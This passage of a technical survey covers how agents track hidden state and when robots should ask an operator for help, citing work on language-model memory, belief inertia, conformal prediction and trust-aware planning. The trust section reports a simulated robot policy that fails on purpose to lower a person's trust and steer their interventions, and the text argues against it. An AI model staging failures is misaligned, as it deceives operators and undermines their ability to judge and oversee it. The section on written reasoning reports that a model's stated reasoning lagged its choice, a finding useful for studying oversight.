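A probe could add a display such as "48% fourth floor, 47% seventh", but those numbers depend on how the engineer trained the probe. The correct beliefs used as training targets usually come from a simulator. If the simulator assumes that the tiger agent's hearing is 85% accurate when it is really 65%, the probe will learn to report 0.970 after two matching sounds, even if the network has learned from real sounds to rely on them less. An engineer who has only records of the true state can train the probe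 on those instead and check its calibration. The probe then gives the best estimate available from the memory, which may be better than the estimate the policy acts on.

Both the probe and the policy can also fail outside the conditions of their training. When Lambrechts and colleagues made their agents take more random actions, the memories carried less information about the belief. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes a related weakness in standard meta-trained agents, which act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain those situations were. It proposes changes to training that make agents behave differently when they lack knowledge, and reports that these work in simple decision experiments. The range of training tasks replaces the designer's model and can be just as wrong, but an engineer has no stored figure for hearing accuracy to look up and correct.

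A learned memory is also harder for an operator to correct than an explicit belief, because a recurrent policy has no entry for the seventh floor that the operator could set to 1. The operator's message has to be a type of observation that the network was trained on, so a designer who wants operators to be able to make corrections has to include them in training. Editing the activations directly would mean changing a working machine without knowing what the effect would be.

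Some world models allow another kind of display because they can turn their codes back into images. The operator could look at 20 simulated continuations and see the robot reach a stairwell in nine of them. This shows the model's predictions without naming any states, but nine out of 20 is a useful probability only if someone has compared such forecasts with what happened.

If the team can write even a rough model, it can run a separate Bayes filter alongside the network and show the operator the filter's belief. The operator can read and correct this belief, but the policy doesn't act on it. If the filter gives the two floors nearly equal probability while the network keeps driving the robot at full speed, the operator has a reason to stop the robot and check. The screen doesn't show whether the network is using a clue that the filter missed or has lost track of the floor.

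## Belief tracking in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model, a network trained to continue text, keeps its memory in words, so an operator can read it without the probe that a recurrent network's memory requires. The operator can read every observation the agent has received and often a written account of its reasoning. But the text may contain no probabilities for the hidden state, and any it does contain may be only weakly related to the agent's next action.

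### The text log as a belief

Most language-model agents run in a loop. A program sends the model its instructions and a log of everything that has happened so far, which is the agent's only memory. The model writes some reasoning and names an action, such as a command or a call to a software tool. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the log, and sends the log back to the model.

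In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) treat the conversation history as the belief state. The model already chooses its actions from this history, so they turn the POMDP into an MDP whose states are histories. Each step appends an action and an observation, so no information is lost. Keeping the history can even be safer than keeping only a probability distribution over states. In the tiger problem, for example, the history preserves the contradictory sounds that would reveal the agent's poor hearing.

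A log contains only the evidence, so the model has to work out what it implies again at every call. Joykirat Singh and colleagues (2026) add that the log grows without limit on long tasks, which dilutes the information that matters. Once the log is longer than the model can read, the program has to cut or summarise it.

*Belief-State Engine* raises a more basic objection. Two logs can imply the same belief but differ as text, so a language model may respond to them differently. In the tiger problem, "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" both give a belief of 0.970 if hearing is known to be 85% accurate. A planner that uses the belief takes the same action after either log, but a language model might open a door after the first and listen again after the second. That difference would be reasonable if the model treated the accuracy of hearing as uncertain, but hard to defend if the logs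 differed only in formatting.

The paper's experiment does not test this objection on a full log, because none of its three agents had one. The experiment compared the agents' actions on 24 pairs of histories with matching beliefs, in a simulated network-intrusion task. The median difference between the two sets of actions was 0 for an agent that saw the exact belief and 0.043 for one that kept a summary in words, out of a maximum of 0.693. An agent that saw only the latest observation also had a median of 0, with the least variation of the three, so an agent can be consistent because it ignores most of its evidence.

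An agent can act differently from the same log because the model usually picks its words partly at random. Abichandani and colleagues measure this by running an agent twice from the same log and comparing the actions in pairs. Each pair scores 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. They add up the scores, giving later disagreements less weight, and train a small network to predict the total from the log alone. When they rewarded Qwen models for low scores, the variation in progress between runs fell in seven of eight settings, by up to 50.5%, and average final progress improved in all eight.

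An operator could use such a score to tell when an agent's next steps are unpredictable, but it doesn't measure the agent's uncertainty about the world. An agent in the tiger problem that always opened a door after one sound would be consistent but would still open the tiger's door 15% of the time.

### Alternatives to the log

Several designs replace the log with something closer to a belief. They differ in what updates it and in what the model reads before acting.

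| Design | Who updates the memory | What the model reads when it chooses an action | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | A program appends each step | The whole log | Only if the model happens to write them |
| Belief in words | The language model | Its latest summary | Usually none |
| Entries with confidence scores | The language model and a fixed formula | The latest observation and the most relevant entries | One score per entry, not calibrated |
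| Outside Bayes filter | The filter | A table of states and probabilities | Exact if the model of the world is correct |
| POMDP written by a language model | A particle filter | Nothing, because a planner chooses | As good as the written model |

### A belief written in words

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, split each step into two calls to the language model:

1. The model receives the task instructions, its previous belief, its last action and the result. It writes a new belief that includes all important new information and nothing about future actions.
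2. The model receives the instructions and the new belief, without the log, and chooses an action.

A belief stated in words can be as good as a probability if it records the right facts. In the tiger problem, "two more sounds from the left than from the right" is a sufficient statistic, whereas "the tiger is probably on the left" could mean a probability of either 0.85 or 0.970.

Lidayan and colleagues tested the method without extra training on five tasks, with 40 instances of each. In Wordle and Mastermind, the agent deduces a secret word or code. In Twenty Questions and Guess My City, it narrows down the possibilities by asking questions. In the fifth task, it diagnoses a customer's problem. They ran each model with the method and with the full log, and compared the results.

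| Model | Largest fall in success rate | Average belief length after 20 steps, as a share of the log |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 50% | 21% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 52% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest loss, but it also compressed the least. In two of the question games, it copied every answer word for word into its belief, which became longer than the log. Its smaller loss is therefore weak evidence that stronger models summarise better.

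Lidayan and colleagues read the model's beliefs and traced many of the failures to two kinds of error. Sometimes the model reasoned badly about a new observation, for example by assuming that a code could not contain the same digit twice. Sometimes it recorded an event that had never happened. These errors carried over into later beliefs because the model could no longer check the log. It often corrected itself when an observation contradicted the belief, but by then it had wasted turns. The errors were most common in Wordle and Mastermind, which always give correct feedback, so noisy sensors did not cause them.

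Training with *belief grading* reduces the problem. The model writes several alternative updates from the same context, and a grader scores each one, for instance by how well past information can be reconstructed from it. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring updates more likely. This cut the gap to the full-log agent from 21% to 8% on a collaborative coding task, and closed it on a number-deduction game with a purpose-built grader. The developers also report 40% higher performance than MEM1, an earlier agent that uses its whole reasoning as memory, while using 67% as much memory.

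*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a more structured record. The agent's belief contains the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions available now, and a few saved observations. At each step, the model decides in a single call whether to save the last observation, estimates whether the current stage is complete, and picks an action. An agent asked to heat milk might have "find the milk" as its current stage and "opened the fridge" among the actions already tried.

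Jiang and colleagues trained the model on successful runs. Another language model labelled the stages and the observations worth saving, and people checked the labels. On eight environments from the AgentGym benchmark, the agent completed 81.0% of tasks, which the researchers report as a 23.9% improvement on the best earlier model that used the full history. The average number of steps fell from 13.0 to 9.5. The shorter memory doesn't account for all of this, because the training also replaced unproductive actions in the examples with the next useful one.

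The paper states that this belief is not a probabilistic estimate of the hidden state. An operator could see that the agent is still looking for the milk and has already tried the fridge, which is often what the operator wants to know. The record doesn't show whether the agent has good reason to look in the cupboard next.

### Memory entries with probabilities

Agents that work over many sessions often store short conclusions in a database and retrieve the relevant ones later. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bad conclusion can keep an agent from finding the evidence that would correct it. If a web service times out a few times and the agent stores "the service has failed", it stops using the service and never finds out that the fault was temporary.

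Their system, BeliefMem, stores several candidate conclusions for each fact. When the agent observes something new, the language model lists the conclusions that the observation supports and rates the strength of the evidence, Δ, between 0 and 1. A conclusion about a new fact enters the memory with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. Further support raises its score p by a rule called *noisy-OR*:

p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99).

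If the observation supports a competing conclusion, the old conclusion's score drops to 0.25. When the agent needs the fact again, it receives up to four candidate conclusions with their scores.

The tiger problem shows how far these scores can be from a correct belief. Suppose the model gives each sound a strength of 0.85 for the side it came from. After two sounds from the left, "tiger on the left" has a score of 0.978, close to the correct 0.970. If the third sound comes from the right, "left" drops to 0.25 and "right" is added at 0.85, but the correct belief still favors the left, with 0.85 for the left and 0.15 for the right. The formula also treats every observation as independent. Three timeouts rated 0.7 each give "the service has failed" a score of 0.973, even if a single brief outage caused all three.

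Liao and colleagues say that the stored values are confidence scores for ranking and updating, not calibrated probabilities. The scores rank conclusions fairly well. In a test on long conversations, the true conclusion ended with the highest score in 87.68% of cases. When the researchers planted false conclusions in the memory, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a version that stored single conclusions.

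The first main test was LoCoMo, a set of questions about conversations of up to 35 sessions. With GPT-4o, BeliefMem had an average F1 score of 42.9, compared with 39.7 for Mem0, the best alternative. F1 measures how much the answers overlap with the correct ones. The second test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a Qwen3 model. BeliefMem completed 58.7% of the tasks, compared with 54.0% for ReadAgent, the best alternative, and 22.4% for an agent with no memory. With half of its stored material, BeliefMem completed 59.9%.

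These results don't show how much the scores contribute. A better measure is the test in which Liao and colleagues kept the scores in memory but hid them from the agent. Success on ALFWorld fell to 51.8%, about eight points below the best result. When they replaced the scored entries with single conclusions, success fell to 28.7%, but that version was a poor example of an ordinary memory, since ReadAgent also stores no probabilities and reached 54.0%.

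An operator who saw "service has failed: 0.97" would probably read it as a 97% chance. Until someone has checked such scores against outcomes, a display should show only the order of the candidates and the observations behind them.

### An outside filter

*Belief-State Engine* leaves the probabilities to a separate program:

1. An ordinary Bayes filter updates the belief from the last action and the new observation.
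2. The program writes the belief as a table, with one line per state and its probability to four decimal places.
3. The language model receives this table and a fixed description of the states, actions and rewards. It never sees the log.
4. The model names an action, and the program carries it out.

Any two histories with the same belief now produce the same prompt, so the objection about logs no longer applies. The operator can read exactly the table that the model received. The paper proves that the combined agent's actions depend on the past only through the belief, but the model can still choose a bad action when the table is correct.

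The paper is a preprint, and its abstract lists six comparison methods, ten variations and a repeat on an open model. The results cover only two of those methods and three of those variations, and omit the open-model repeat, because the full plan would have needed about 100,000 paid calls. All the results use GPT-4o.

In the tiger tests, agents that never chose to listen opened the correct door about as often as one sound would allow, so the agent seems to hear one sound before its first decision. The table combines the main comparison, which used 40 episodes, with later runs of 25 episodes each.

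| Agent | Correct door | Average discounted reward | Average number of times it listened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the latest sound | 32 of 40 | −12.0 | 0 |
| Keeps a belief in words | 32 of 40 | −12.0 | 0 |
| Sees the filter's belief | 38 of 40 | +3.1 | 1.45 |
| Sees the filter's belief, later run | 21 of 25 | −9.2 | 1.28 |
| Filter without the prediction step | 23 of 25 | −0.2 | 1.40 |
| Filter without the correction step | 1 of 25 | −16.1 | 19.04 |

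The main comparison favours the filter, although GPT-4o still listened too little. Each test episode ends when the agent opens a door, so the agent has no reason to hurry on to the next pair. After one sound, an ideal agent would keep listening until one side led by three, which would take 3.2 more sounds on average and lead to the correct choice 99.5% of the time. GPT-4o listened less than half as often and was right 95% of the time. In the later run, the same setup was right only 84% of the time, no better than trusting a single sound. The version without the prediction step did better than the full filter, but that step makes no difference while the tiger stays put, so a gap of that size can arise by chance. The paper also claims that only the filter agent's confidence interval for reward excludes zero, but the reported interval, −4.41 to 8.24, includes zero.

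The comparison with a belief in words is limited because the agent that stated its belief in words opened a door on its first turn in every episode, so it never had to revise that belief. Its recorded belief was always 50–50, which is also the value the evaluation assigned when it could not extract probabilities from the text. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about methods that depend on repeated updates, such as that of Lidayan and colleagues.

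On the intrusion task, which has 64 possible states, the agent that expressed its belief in words had the highest average reward. It averaged 7.9, compared with −2.8 for the filter agent and −5.4 for the agent that saw only the latest observation. The confidence intervals overlap too much to show that any of the three is clearly best. In a later run with the same settings, the filter agent averaged 6.1.

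In both tasks, the filter receives the correct transition and observation models, which an agent in an office or on a computer network would not have. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) also uses a hand-written belief in its experiments, to test whether a belief helps the language model before taking on the harder problem of how to learn one. With a correct model, an ordinary planner can also choose the action. In these tiger tests, the rule "listen until one side leads by three" is optimal and needs no language model. Comparisons with two such planners, QMDP and POMCP, were planned but not run. A language model would be more useful where the rewards are hard to write down, or where the operator gives instructions in ordinary language.

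### Language models that write the POMDP

Curtis and colleagues use the language model to supply the missing model of the world. The belief planner described earlier then does the rest. Their system, POMDP Coder, works as follows:

1. A person defines in code what a state, an action and an observation consist of, and records ten demonstrations.
2. The language model writes four short programs, for the starting state, the transitions, the observations and the rewards.
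3. The system checks how many of the recorded examples each program could have produced, and sends the failures back to the language model for repair.
4. A particle filter tracks the belief with these programs, and the planner chooses the actions.
5. After each episode, the system adds the new data and repairs the programs again.

The tests of POMDP Coder covered the tiger problem, Rock Sample and five small grid worlds, with five separate learning runs of ten episodes each. POMDP Coder matched or beat every alternative that had to learn from the demonstrations. One alternative used the same information but prompted the language model directly for each action. It sometimes did well, but it often got stuck in loops and walked into obstacles despite having examples of collisions.

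When the physical robot searched for an apple, the language model inferred from the demonstrations that the apple was always on one type of furniture, which narrowed the starting belief. In the small room, a robot that initially treated every location as equally likely still found the apple in all ten runs, so the better belief could only save time. With that same uniform starting belief, the robot failed in two of ten runs in the larger lobby.

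The check in step 3 has a serious gap because it tests only whether a program gives each recorded example a probability above zero. In the tiger problem, a program that models listening as 65% accurate passes as easily as one that models it as 85% accurate, because both give each sound a nonzero probability whichever door the tiger is behind. Only the 85% program gives the correct belief of 0.970 after two matching sounds. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours overly broad distributions. They tried measures that compare probabilities, but found these more prone to overfitting.

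The method also needs the true states after each episode. These were easy to get in the apple search, where finding the apple revealed the only unknown. They would be much harder to get for an agent diagnosing a network fault that nobody fully explains. Because a person defines what a state consists of, the language model cannot add a possibility that the definition leaves out, such as a tiger behind each door.

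The programs are short enough for an engineer to read, so one who knows that the microphone is faulty can find the line with 0.85 and change it. The language model takes no part in choosing actions, so the operator doesn't have to wonder whether the model is following the belief on the screen.

### Holding to a belief against new observations

An agent can overlook information in its own log even after reading it. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, describe a household agent that sees a knife on a table, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and searches for one. They found that overlooking observations in this way was the main failure in unsuccessful ALFWorld runs, for both prompt-only and trained agents.

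To find out why, they collected 100 such cases and inserted a yes-or-no question, such as whether the key is in the box, at three points in the log. They measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" and subtracted its preference when it saw the question without any log. Before the action, the agents leaned only slightly either way. After the action but before its result, they strongly expected the wrong answer. The result shifted them a little towards the truth, but on average they still favoured the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues call this *belief inertia*. In terms of the Bayes filter, the agents carried out the prediction step but barely corrected the prediction after seeing the result.

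When the researchers added a true description of the situation to the log, the agents answered correctly and completed more of the tasks. The agents could therefore use the right information when it was stated clearly. The 100 cases were chosen because the agent had ignored something, so they don't show how often inertia occurs in ordinary use.

The proposed remedy makes the model write down what it expected the last action to do, whether the observation agrees, and an updated belief before it acts. With DeepSeek V3.2 and a ReAct prompt, which has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose only from 47.6% to 49.8%. Small models trained to use the procedure gained more. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 70.8% to 79.1% on the same tasks after reinforcement learning. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, a version trained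 only on examples went from 13.7% to 45.3%.

In the paper's formula, the model writes its "expectation" after it receives the new observation, so it could adjust the expectation to fit. In a stricter version, the model would predict the result before acting, and the prediction would be saved. An operator could then compare the prediction with the result and notice when the agent had dismissed an unexpected result.

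Models can also misjudge how much weight to give evidence. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama-3.1-70B for 1,084 beliefs about an opponent's hand in two-player poker. They compared the answers with two calculated beliefs, one based on the cards alone and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the one based on the cards alone, which suggests that it gave the opponent's actions too little weight. The difference was small, at 0.014 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, and the model is now old.

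### Whether the stated uncertainty drives the action

A language-model agent may write "I am 60% sure the fault is in the database" and then restart the web server. The 60% may be wrong, or it may be right but not influence the choice. Calibration tests check only for the first problem, and most of the evidence comes from single questions. Large models have been found to be roughly calibrated on factual questions, but *Belief-State Engine* points out that this is not evidence about beliefs a model revises over many steps.

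In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the second possibility with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. It saw the whole grid at every step, so any uncertainty came from how the model processed the text.

They measured the *belief-action gap*, the expected value the agent gives up by not taking the best action under its own belief:

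gap = maxₐ′ Σₛ b(s) V(s, a′) − Σₛ b(s) V(s, a).

Here b is the belief, a is the action taken and V is the value of each action in each state. Suppose a tiger agent with one action left opens a door at a belief of 0.85. That action has an expected value of −6.5, while the best available action has a value of −1, so the gap is 5.5. A gap of zero means that the action fits the belief, even if the belief is wrong.

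Okcu and colleagues estimated the belief b by probing the network's activations, and the values V from the agent's choices. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when they forced the model to act at once and 0.268 after it had written its reasoning. The decoded belief became less certain during the reasoning, so the reasoning seems to have made the action fit the belief better without giving the model a clearer picture of the grid. However, the sizes of these gaps are doubtful because the estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's unreasoned actions on new states and 45% of its reasoned ones, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

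A simpler test gave clearer results. The researchers cut off the written reasoning at many points and made the model choose a direction immediately. Its preferred direction changed six times on average, then settled about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions the model stated its choice in the text, and in all but about one of these its preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. An operator who follows the reasoning as it appears may therefore still be reading a comparison of options after the model's preference has settled.

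Okcu and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning affects its action. When they gave the model the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision and forced it to choose an action, the action followed the borrowed text. Editing the model's activations had much less effect, even where a probe could read them well. The model's stated beliefs were less closely linked to its choices. When asked about its situation in separate calls, the model became less uncertain as it approached a decision, but changes in particular beliefs did not consistently explain changes in its preferred action. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

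These figures come from one fairly small model in a world with no hidden state, so they may not carry over exactly to larger models or to real uncertainty. But in the wall example, a correct report did not prevent the wrong action, which is a warning for any system that uses a model's stated confidence to decide whether to ask for help.

When the model reads a separate written belief before acting, as it does in the designs of Lidayan and colleagues and *Belief-State Engine*, an engineer can test whether the belief affects its actions by editing the text instead of the activations. In the tiger problem, the engineer could replace "two more sounds from the left" with "equally many sounds from each side" and see whether the model now listens instead of opening a door. If it does, an operator can correct the agent by editing the same line. Otherwise, the operator shouldn't rely on the stated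 belief to predict what the agent will do.

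## Deciding when to consult the operator

An operator can often supply a fact that the machine's sensors can't, but a question takes up the operator's time, delays the task, and may get a wrong answer or none. A planner can treat asking as another action, one that carries a penalty, leaves the world unchanged, and produces an observation that depends on the hidden state. The planner should ask when the answer could improve its next action by more than the penalty.

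### What an answer is worth

Suppose that an action has a value of +10 if it is safe and −100 if it is not, and that declining has a value of 0. If the machine assigns a probability of p to the action being safe, the expected value of acting is 110p − 100. Without the operator's help, the machine should act only if p is above about 0.909.

As with any other observation, the value of asking is the expected reward with the answer minus the expected reward without it. At a belief of 0.90 that acting is safe, acting has an expected reward of −1, so the machine would decline and earn 0. An operator who is always right would say "safe" 90% of the time, and the machine would then act and earn 10, so the answer is worth 9.

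An operator who is right 90% of the time correctly says "safe" with probability 0.81 and wrongly says it with probability 0.01. If the machine acts only on that answer, its expected score is 0.81 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.1.

At a belief of 0.99, acting without help is worth 8.9. A perfect operator would raise this to 9.9, so that operator's answer is worth 1. An answer from the operator who is right 90% of the time is worth nothing, because even "not safe" would lower the belief only to 0.917, and the machine would still act.

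| Belief in "safe" | Entropy in bits | Best action without asking | Value of a perfect operator | Value of an operator who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | Decline | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | Decline | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | Decline | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | Act | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | Act | 1.0 | 0 |

A machine that asks when its entropy is highest would ask the imperfect operator at a belief of 0.50, where the answer is useless because "safe" would raise the belief only to 0.90, too low to change its decision. A machine that asks whenever its confidence is below 95% would also ask at 0.50, but not at 0.96, where the answer is still worth 2.6. If each question carries a penalty of 2, the machine should ask this operator when its belief is between about 0.63 and 0.97.

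That range depends on the stakes. If the penalty for an unsafe action were 10 instead of 100, a perfect answer at a belief of 0.90 would be worth 1 and the imperfect answer would be worth 0. A single confidence threshold therefore can't suit both an action that risks spilling a drink and one that risks starting a fire.

The calculation also depends on the operator's accuracy, which the designer may overestimate. If the designer assumes the operator is right 90% of the time, the expected gain from following the operator at a belief of 0.70 is 3.3. If the operator is actually right 70% of the time, acting whenever the operator says "safe" loses 4.1 on average.

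### People who are busy or mistaken

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, apply this reasoning to a robot that asks people in nearby offices where it is. The people don't tell it which way to go. They call their model a human observation provider POMDP (HOP-POMDP). Each person has an availability α, an accuracy η and a cost of interruption λ. When the robot asks a question, it gets a correct answer with probability αη, a wrong one with probability α(1 − η), and no answer with probability 1 − α. The model includes λ only if the person answers, on the assumption that an unanswered question did not disturb anyone.

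In one small test problem, a robot's first move takes it to one room with probability 0.75 and to another with probability 0.25. The two rooms require opposite next moves. The correct move earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 10. Without help, the robot averages 5 points. If someone in each room always answers correctly and each question deducts 1 point, it averages 9.

A planner can also learn from getting no answer. If the person in the likelier room answers 70% of the time and the person in the other room answers 40% of the time, an unanswered question lowers the probability of the likelier room from 0.75 to 0.60.

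Unlike a noisy sensor, a person usually gives the same answer when asked again. A robot that counts the repeated answer as new evidence becomes overconfident, like the tiger agent whose two microphones always made the same errors. When the policy calls for a question and the person isn't there, Rosenthal and colleagues have the robot take the best other action according to QMDP.

The designer may not know in advance which people are helpful, so the robot learns this while working. In one simulation of 5,000 runs, it estimated availabilities of 67% and 41% when the true values were 70% and 40%. It recomputed its policy 20 to 30 times, while earlier learning methods did so thousands of times or more on problems of similar size.

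The estimates can stay biased, however, because a robot that doesn't know where it is can't tell which person failed to respond. The method's average reward was 3.0, compared with 4.7 for a simpler version that always followed its current best policy. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer their method because the simpler one earned very little when it happened to start on the path with less help.

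They also modelled part of their own building, using availability data from a study of 78 offices. The planned route was longer than the shortest path but passed more people who were likely to be in their offices. The longer route makes sense if getting lost is a serious problem, but the paper gives no success rates for either route.

An operator may also prefer to say "turn left" without explaining why. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* treats such a suggestion as an observation of the state. If turning left is correct on the fourth floor but wrong on the seventh, the suggestion makes the fourth floor more probable. The planner assumes the operator shares its objective, so it uses its own policy to estimate how likely each suggestion is in each state. In simulation, this method worked better than simply obeying and tolerated some poor suggestions.

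### Prediction sets for robots that ask

The methods so far need a probability for each state and an observation model for the operator. A robot that plans with a language model often has neither. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, offer a method called KnowNo that requires only scores for the possible actions and a set of labelled examples. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo proceeds as follows:

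1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the letters, and the program records the probability it gives to each.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off.
4. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose from the remaining options.

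The cut-off comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for building sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability. The designer collects 400 scenarios and labels the correct option in each. The error score for a scenario is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. For a success target of 85%, the program sorts the 400 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st as q̂. The cut-off is 1 − q̂. If q̂ is 0.85, for example, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

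If a new scenario comes from the same distribution as the examples, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 341 is therefore at least 341/401, or 85%. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets, which leads to more questions for the operator.

The 85% guarantee is an average over all the example sets the designer might have collected. To be 99% sure that a particular set of 400 examples gives at least 85%, the designer must aim for about 89%. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each sequence by the lowest probability the model assigned to any of its correct steps. Using the resulting cut-off at every step extends the guarantee to the whole task.

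The researchers tested the method on real robots with PaLM 2, a Google language model. They compared it with a method that adds options, from most to least probable according to the model, until their total probability passes a threshold. They set that threshold so that both methods would produce the same number of correct plans in simulation.

| | Sorting toy food, several steps | Kitchen tasks, one step |
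|---|---|---|
| Success target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans with KnowNo | 76% | 87% |
| Tasks completed with KnowNo | 74% | 76% |
| How often KnowNo asked | 58% of steps | 67% of tasks |
| How often the comparison method asked | 72% of steps | 81% of tasks |
| Correct plans without any help | 41% | 62% |

The plans met their targets, and the robot asked for help less often than it did with the comparison method, though it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting runs. In the kitchen, however, it completed only 76% of tasks against a target of 85%. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out every step it plans, that the text description of the scene is correct, and that the person always gives the right answer. Ren and colleagues list all three assumptions as limitations. The proof also doesn't cover a robot that moves to a home where people make different requests from those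 in the examples.

The guarantee also doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. Putting an apple in the wrong bin counts as one failure, and so does putting a metal bowl in the microwave. With the payoffs in the earlier example, a robot that met its 85% target by acting safely 85% of the time and unsafely the other 15% would have an average payoff of -6.5, while declining every task would give a payoff of 0. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, contrasts KnowNo's statistical rule with an uncalibrated confidence threshold. Calibration is an improvement, but the designer still has to choose the target based on how much harm a failure could do, and may need a different target for each kind of task.

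### Fewer unnecessary questions

A robot can meet KnowNo's target and still ask for help at the wrong times. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, measured this with two rates on 200 household tasks, using GPT-4 Turbo and a target of 85%. The *over-ask rate* is the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot asked for help. The *overstep rate* is the share of its unassisted choices that were wrong or overconfident.

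Their own method gives the language model worked examples to reason from before it chooses. They built a store of 400 tasks in which a person marked the valid options and the model explained why they were valid. For each new task, the program retrieves the three most similar examples. The model can then either name the valid options directly or use the conformal procedure.

| Method | Success | Asked for help | Over-ask rate | Overstep rate |
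|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Worked examples with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Worked examples, options named directly | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo came close to its 85% target, yet more than a third of the choices it made without help were wrong. The target covers all tasks, including the many that a person settled. An operator who hears "85% guaranteed" may well think the figure applies when the robot acts alone and nobody is checking.

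The version that names the options directly had the highest success rate and the lowest over-ask and overstep rates, but it has no guarantee. It would be a reasonable choice if the designer can keep testing it on new tasks. The conformal version is easier to justify if the examples are representative and someone has to commit to an error rate in advance.

Another approach is to train the model to produce smaller sets. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) adds a training penalty when a wrong action passes the cut-off along with the correct one. The penalty doesn't apply while the correct action is missing from the set, so the model learns to include that action before it learns to exclude others.

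The test used a small Gemma model in a simulated grid world with six possible actions. At a target of 95%, the robot asked for help on 12.7% of steps after ordinary training and 9.7% with the new penalty. The share of missions without a single question rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. The benefit depended heavily on the target and was smallest for designers who need high reliability, whose robots ask most. At 85%, requests for help fell from 3.7% to 1.0% of steps, but at 96% they fell only from 14.4% to 13.3%.

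### Planning around the operator's trust

Operators sometimes act without being asked, for instance by stopping the robot when its next move looks risky. Whether they do depends partly on how much they trust the robot, which the robot can't observe. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) adds trust to the hidden state of a POMDP, as a level from 1 to 7. The robot updates its belief about this level from its own successes and failures and from whether the operator steps in.

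In their experiments, a robot arm clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The reward for success is 1 for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The penalty for failure is 0 for a bottle, 4 for the can and 9 for the glass. The person can take over any object, and the reward is then 0.

Chen and colleagues fitted two models to data from 222 people online. One describes how trust changes after each outcome, and the other describes when people step in. In the second model, the probability that a person lets the robot continue is

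1 / (1 + e^−v), where v = b × (reward for success) + (1 − b) × (reward for failure).

Here b is the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success, which rises with trust. A person who puts that chance at 60% for the glass lets the robot continue 14% of the time, while a person who puts it at 90% does so 86% of the time. Including trust made the model fit people's choices only slightly better, even though it gave the model more parameters to adjust.

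The resulting policy moved the bottles first and the glass last. A robot that ignored trust started with the glass, which had the highest reward. The trust-based policy led to 31% fewer interventions on the glass in an online experiment with 201 people, and 71% fewer in an experiment with 20 people and a real robot. The robot never failed in these experiments, so every intervention was unnecessary. A fixed order of bottles, can and glass would probably have worked about as well, so the results are stronger evidence for starting with easy objects than for tracking each person's trust.

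Under the same model, a robot can do better by lowering the person's trust. Chen and colleagues computed a policy for a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time and can also fail on purpose. The robot tries the can first to see whether the person steps in. If the person doesn't, it deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person will take the glass. In simulation this policy averaged −1.36, against −1.65 for one that maximised trust.

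Nobody tested the deliberate failures on people, and they are hard to recommend. In the model, people judge the robot by its performance and don't suspect it of staging failures. Once an operator learns that the robot does stage them, every failure becomes harder to interpret. The arm in the study could not speak, but a robot that can speak should tell the operator that it usually drops glasses.

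Later models estimate more about the user. In *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues propose a POMDP that estimates a user's ability as well as trust, and penalizes the robot for the mental effort its advice requires. They had collected preliminary data from 36 people but had not yet trained the policy.

Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, model the person's goal and abilities, and the person's belief about what the robot can do. In their shopping task, only the person knows the list, and neither partner can pick up every item. A robot that ignored the person's abilities could conclude that she doesn't want an item when she just can't lift it. In a study with 28 people, the fuller model earned higher rewards.

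### When the objective is hidden

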